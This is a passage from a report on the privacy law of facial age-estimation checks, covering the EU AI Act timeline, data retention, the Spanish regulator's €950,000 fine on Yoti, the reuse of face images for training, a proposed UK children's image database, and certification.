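The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, and lawmakers fast-tracked the AI part so that it would take effect before that deadline (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The AI part became law on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). It postponed the high-risk rules but not the transparency duties (COBALT, *Digital Omnibus on AI*). *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives the new date for Annex III.

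| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Duty to tell people about biometric categorisation |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III |
| 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

Until December 2027, even a system that clearly belongs in Annex III has no high-risk duties under the AI Act. The GDPR applies in the meantime, as does the AI Act's duty to inform, which is the main requirement the act currently adds to an age check.

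### After the estimate

#### What the website receives

King & Spalding's *When Regulators Build the Age Verification App* advises companies that EU platforms may not collect more personal data than strictly necessary to determine a user's age. Telling a website that a user is 52 would break that rule, because the law does not require the website to know the user's exact age.

*Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) warns that a company which vouches for someone's age from an existing account may pass on a username or a full date of birth. Depending on the design, the company may also learn which service the person is trying to use and when, even if the website never receives the person's name. France's media regulator, Arcom, therefore requires adult websites to offer at least one method in which the website does not learn who the visitor is and the age checker does not learn which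 website the visitor is using.

#### Deletion

The GDPR sets no fixed time limit for keeping a face image. An organisation may keep it only as long as its purpose requires. If the purpose is to estimate someone's age, the image is no longer needed once the software has produced the estimate. A supplier that wants to keep the image longer needs another purpose, such as investigating fraud, and a reason why that purpose justifies the extra time.

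Users mostly have to trust providers to delete their data. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026), a study of European age checks on adult websites, contrasts the industry's promises of immediate deletion with evidence that some providers that present themselves as privacy-first embedded third-party tracking and advertising identifiers in their software. It also cites the compromise of an age verification company in 2024 and the Discord breach of 2025 as signs that such companies attract extortion.

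Yoti's data practices are also in dispute. Researchers from Georgia Tech and the University of California, Irvine, said at a security conference that Yoti shares personal information, including biometric data, with other companies. Biometric Update's *Biometrics regulations, misconceptions threaten to undermine EUDI Wallets* reports that Yoti called the claim about biometric data "wholly false" and invited the researchers to nominate an independent expert to review the findings. Researchers usually find trackers by recording what an app sends from a phone, but this doesn't show what a server does with a picture after receiving it.

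#### Challenging the result

People who are wrongly refused should have a remedy. According to POST, the ICO has warned that age estimation may be unfair if people cannot challenge the result. The GDPR also gives people a right to human review of some fully automated decisions, but only those with legal or similarly significant effects. Losing an account full of messages and photographs might qualify, but a single refusal by an adult website probably would not if another method of proving age is available.

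Deleting face images promptly makes it harder to challenge a wrong age estimate. If the software takes a 19-year-old for 16 and the supplier has deleted his selfie, nobody can re-examine it. He then needs a fresh check by another method, which is also more useful to him, because a reviewer looking at the same picture would only be guessing too. Deletion mainly affects auditors, who cannot measure how often a live system errs without the images. An operator can reduce this problem without keeping any faces by recording which method each person used, whether they passed, and whether a later document check overturned the result.

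### Spain's fine on Yoti

On 10 March 2026, the AEPD published the most detailed European decision on how long an age-check company may keep face data. The regulator fined Yoti €950,000, about 6% of the €15 million revenue figure it used to set a proportionate penalty. It had opened a preliminary investigation in December 2023.

| Breach of the GDPR | Fine | What the AEPD objected to |
|---|---|---|
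| Article 9, special category data | €500,000 | Yoti stored face templates without a valid legal basis |
| Article 7, consent | €200,000 | A box allowing research use of users' data was ticked by default |
| Article 5, storage limits | €250,000 | Yoti kept several kinds of data longer than it needed them |

#### Biometric data

A new user of the Digital ID app uploads an identity document and takes a selfie, and the app stores a face template. When the user changes their PIN or recovers their account, the app compares a new scan with that template. Yoti argued that this authenticates people without uniquely identifying them. The AEPD rejected the distinction and treated minors' use of the app as an aggravating factor.

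Yoti now accepts that a stored template is special category data. According to PPC Land, the dispute has narrowed to whether a company may make a face scan the only way into an account. Consent must be freely given, so in the AEPD's view users need an alternative to the scan.

The Age Verification Providers Association, a trade body, argues that the alternatives to face checks defeat the purpose because a teenager can borrow an older sibling's PIN but not their face. Even passkeys, the login credentials stored on a device, no longer solve this, because Apple and Google now let groups share them. Biometric Update's *AVPA warns that Spanish regulator’s biometrics decision could tank EU Wallet scheme* reports the association's fear that companies would have to weaken their security or leave any country that follows Spain.

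The argument for requiring a face scan is strong for an app that proves age, because a user who shares access and the person who borrows it both want to get around the check. It is weaker for changing a PIN or deleting an account, because users have good reason to keep strangers out of their own accounts. The specifications for the EU's planned identity wallet accept a PIN as well as a biometric, so European lawmakers have not treated a face scan as essential.

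#### Retention

The AEPD examined each kind of data against the purpose for which Yoti had collected it.

| Data | How long Yoti kept it | The AEPD's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Face template | While the account was active, or three years after its last use | The check for a live person ended at sign-up, and the user might never need account recovery |
| Location worked out from the internet address | Five years | Yoti needed it only to find out which country's age rules applied |
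| Images of fraudulent documents | Up to two years | Training fraud software is a different purpose from checking an identity |
| Video from the liveness check | Up to 30 days | The video has no further use once the check is complete |

Biometric Update's *Spain’s AEPD fines Yoti $1.1M for biometric data handling violations* objects that the regulator never explained how account recovery could work without data stored for that purpose. This is a fair criticism of the regulator's reasoning on templates, because nobody knows in advance who will lose a phone. Yoti could ask users whether they want a template stored for account recovery, which would also help with consent. The objection does not apply to the location data, which Yoti kept for five years but needed only once.

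#### How far the decision reaches age estimation

Accounts differ on whether the Spanish decision's finding on biometric data applies to facial age estimation. Yoti said that "the findings relate to the Digital ID app only", and Biometric Update agrees that the finding does not concern facial age estimation. PPC Land describes an unresolved tension between the decision and the ICO's view that age estimation used purely for categorisation falls outside Article 9.

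The ICO and the AEPD assessed different technologies, so their positions are closer than they appear. The ICO was considering software that estimates age without comparing faces. The AEPD penalised the storage of face templates and their comparison with later scans, which is face recognition, and the ICO would also treat the data used for that as special category data. The fine therefore does not show that a website is breaking the law if it only estimates ages and deletes the selfie.

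The decision affects age estimation through its training data. The Digital ID app let Yoti use people's data to train and improve its age estimation software unless they switched this setting off. Websites that buy only the estimator may therefore be using a product that Yoti improved with pictures for which, in the AEPD's view, it lacked valid consent.

#### The appeal

Yoti rejected the decision "in the strongest possible terms" and appealed to the Audiencia Nacional, Spain's national court. Yoti said it had answered the regulator's requests for information without being told it was under investigation. In April, Lauwereys and Brandstätter (2026) reported in *Digital wallet Yoti sees Spanish GDPR fine temporarily suspended* that Yoti would not have to pay the fine during the appeal.

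Yoti nevertheless removed the app from Spanish app stores on 10 September. Its stated reason, according to MLex's *Yoti pulls Spanish ID app after €950,000 fine over processing biometric data* (2026), is that compliance would mean offering a login without biometrics, which it considers less secure. Existing users can keep the app but receive no updates. Those who want their data deleted must delete their own accounts, because Yoti says its privacy controls prevent it from doing so for them. The court has not published a hearing date.

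### Reusing images for training

Suppliers want to reuse pictures because the accuracy of their age estimates depends on them. Yoti divides its training faces into 144 combinations of 12 age ranges, four gender groupings and three ranges of skin tone. It needs enough pictures for each combination, and the youngest age ranges are the hardest to fill.

The supplier could easily add the smoker's selfie to its training data, but the GDPR does not let a company collect data for one purpose and then use it for an incompatible one. The supplier needs a lawful basis for training on her picture, which in practice means asking her separately and accepting a refusal. An opt-in box will yield fewer pictures than Yoti's default did, and perhaps a less representative set, since the people who agree may differ from those who don't. The resulting loss of accuracy is real, but it cannot justify treating silence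 as consent. Yoti's research data covered users aged 13 to 18 and could include voice recordings, device information, health-related information and estimated skin tone, as well as faces.

To extend its age estimator to children aged 6 to 12, Yoti collected pictures through an online portal that required an adult's consent and through a South African family welfare organisation that worked with schools. The ICO advised against the South African collection because of its data protection implications. The pictures might have made the software fairer to African children, but families may find it hard to refuse a welfare organisation that approaches them through a school.

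#### Three options for a British database

DSIT concluded that the market will not produce a good collection of children's face images by itself, and considered whether the government should create one. It regards consent as the only viable legal basis.

| Option | Contents | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test pictures of under-represented groups, especially children | Lowest cost and risk | Results may be hard to compare |
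| 2 | Test pictures that represent the whole population | Better comparison between products | May duplicate NIST's evaluation |
| 3 | Test pictures of the whole population, plus training pictures of under-represented groups | Could improve the software itself | Roughly ten times the data and cost, with more risk of misuse |

The cost estimates come from an industry workshop, where one participant suggested that a test collection would need at least 15,000 people at about £50 each, or £750,000. Another told DSIT separately that £50 seemed sensible. At ten times that total, Option 3 would cost about £7.5 million.

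If the 15,000 people in Option 2 represented the whole population from birth to 80, there would be fewer than 190 of each age. An ethnic group that makes up 4% of the population would contribute seven or eight 17-year-olds, far too few to measure how often the software passes them as adults. Option 1 could concentrate on those teenagers. Suppliers at the workshop preferred Option 2 because a representative sample makes products easier to compare, but Option 1 would show more about whom the software serves worst.

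Options 1 and 2 also make consent simpler, because only a few testers would see the pictures and the organisers could name them in advance. Under Option 3, many companies would need access, and the organisers might have to ask every family again whenever a new one applied. DSIT suggests defining at the start which kinds of developer qualify, so that one consent covers them all. That is practical, but parents would be agreeing to access by companies that may not exist yet, and a broader definition would make their consent less specific.

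DSIT recommends starting small and expanding only if the first phase helps. It found no existing collection or technique, such as computer-generated faces, that could fill the gaps. It also considered a cheaper competition for innovative methods, but found no evidence that a lack of money is holding research back, and the winners would probably still need real faces to test on.

The argument for publicly funding the database is that better checks would benefit children whose families never buy the software. However, DSIT could not show how much accuracy would improve, and digital identity services may replace face estimates before the database is ready. A small collection of images for testing is therefore easier to justify than a large one for training.

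#### Older public collections

Developers without such a database have often used public collections. DSIT lists several, including MORPH, IMDB-Wiki, Adience, FG-Net and MEDS, which raise different ethical problems. Adience contains family and holiday pictures collected from the photo-sharing site Flickr. FG-Net has about a thousand pictures of 82 people, many of them as children. MEDS consists of American police photographs of people who have since died. The GDPR does not protect the dead, so using MEDS may be lawful in Europe, but those people never agreed to it and their families have no say.

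Researchers can fairly reply that they gathered these pictures when norms were looser, and that public collections let outsiders check results that companies would otherwise keep to themselves. Commercial use is harder to defend and hard to detect. Stakeholders told DSIT that some suppliers do not disclose where their training pictures come from, and that some pictures come from countries with weak data protection. The suppliers regard these sources as commercially sensitive.

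Deleting a collection of face images does not change a model already trained on it, so the FTC has ordered companies to delete the software as well. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete face recognition algorithms developed with users' photographs. In 2022 it required the owner of Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children, to delete any algorithms derived from data collected without parents' permission. The European Data Protection Board advised in Opinion 28/2024 that European regulators may also order the erasure of a model trained on unlawfully processed data. The AEPD ordered Yoti to show, within six months of its decision becoming final, that its processing complies with the GDPR, but did not order it to delete a model.

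The AI Act already allowed developers of high-risk systems to use special category data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias under strict conditions. The 2026 amendments extended the legal basis for this work, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This helps suppliers that want to label test faces by ethnicity, but they still have to obtain the face images.

### What audits and standards check

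The European Data Protection Board's Statement 1/2025 sets out ten principles for age assurance. Among other requirements, a check must be effective, use the least intrusive method available, keep data only for a short time, and not create new ways to track or profile people. The statement is not legally binding, but it shows how the regulators that issue fines interpret the GDPR. PPC Land argues that Yoti's app fell short of the principles on intrusiveness, profiling and retention.

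ISO/IEC 27566-1:2025 describes what a good age-check system should provide, including its functions, performance, privacy, security and acceptability to users. It gives buyers and auditors a common vocabulary, and suppliers can follow it in any country. Lawmakers and regulators decide how accurate a check must be, so a shop cannot tell from a supplier's claim to follow the standard how many 17-year-olds will pass.

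In the UK, the Age Check Certification Scheme can accredit age estimation products, according to POST. An outside assessor can test the software on faces of known age, read the supplier's policies and contracts, and confirm that the system deletes pictures as promised on the day of the visit. The customer has to trust that it still does so a month later, after a software update. The 7-Eleven tablets started photographing customers again because of a default setting that nobody had noticed.

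Yoti had passed outside checks before the Spanish fine. Its Digital ID app was certified under the UK government's framework for digital identity services, and the case file includes an audit of its security controls covering 2022. Auditors typically check whether a company has suitable controls and follows them. A company can follow its policy of keeping location data for five years and still break the law because that is too long.

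A member of the UK Parliament asked in March 2026 what the Spanish findings meant for British users. In its written answer, published as UK Parliament's *Yoti* (2026), the government said it had passed the findings to the body that certified the app. If that body finds a fault, Yoti must fix it or lose its certificate, and the government can also remove the app from the official register. The government added that Yoti's continued presence on the register should reassure users. This is reasonable under the framework's own rules, but the certifier had approved the app before a foreign regulator raised the problem.

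Countries also differ in what they require of the organisations that certifiers assess.

| | Main rule on the face image | Age below which a parent usually consents | Keeping the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | GDPR, plus a duty under the AI Act to inform people | 13 to 16, depending on the country | No longer than the purpose requires |
| UK | UK GDPR, with no equivalent of the AI Act | 13 | No longer than the purpose requires |
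| US | No general federal privacy law; COPPA for children, and state laws such as Illinois's | 13 | Under COPPA, only as long as reasonably necessary |
| Canada | Consent, which must be express when software makes face templates | 13 in the federal regulator's view, 14 in Quebec | Only as long as the purpose requires |
| Australia | Consent for face templates, which are sensitive information | No fixed age; depends on the child's understanding | Platforms must destroy data from the under-16 checks after use |

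The largest gap is in the United States, where adults in states without a biometric privacy law have little protection beyond the FTC's power to act against unfair or deceptive conduct. That power works best when a company has broken a promise. Australia has the strictest rule on deletion, but it covers only checks for the social media age limit, so it would not have applied to a survey tablet in a petrol station.

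The EU's rules may change again. The package that amended the AI Act also proposed changes to the GDPR. White & Case notes that the European Parliament and the member states were still negotiating the GDPR changes when the AI amendments took effect in July 2026.
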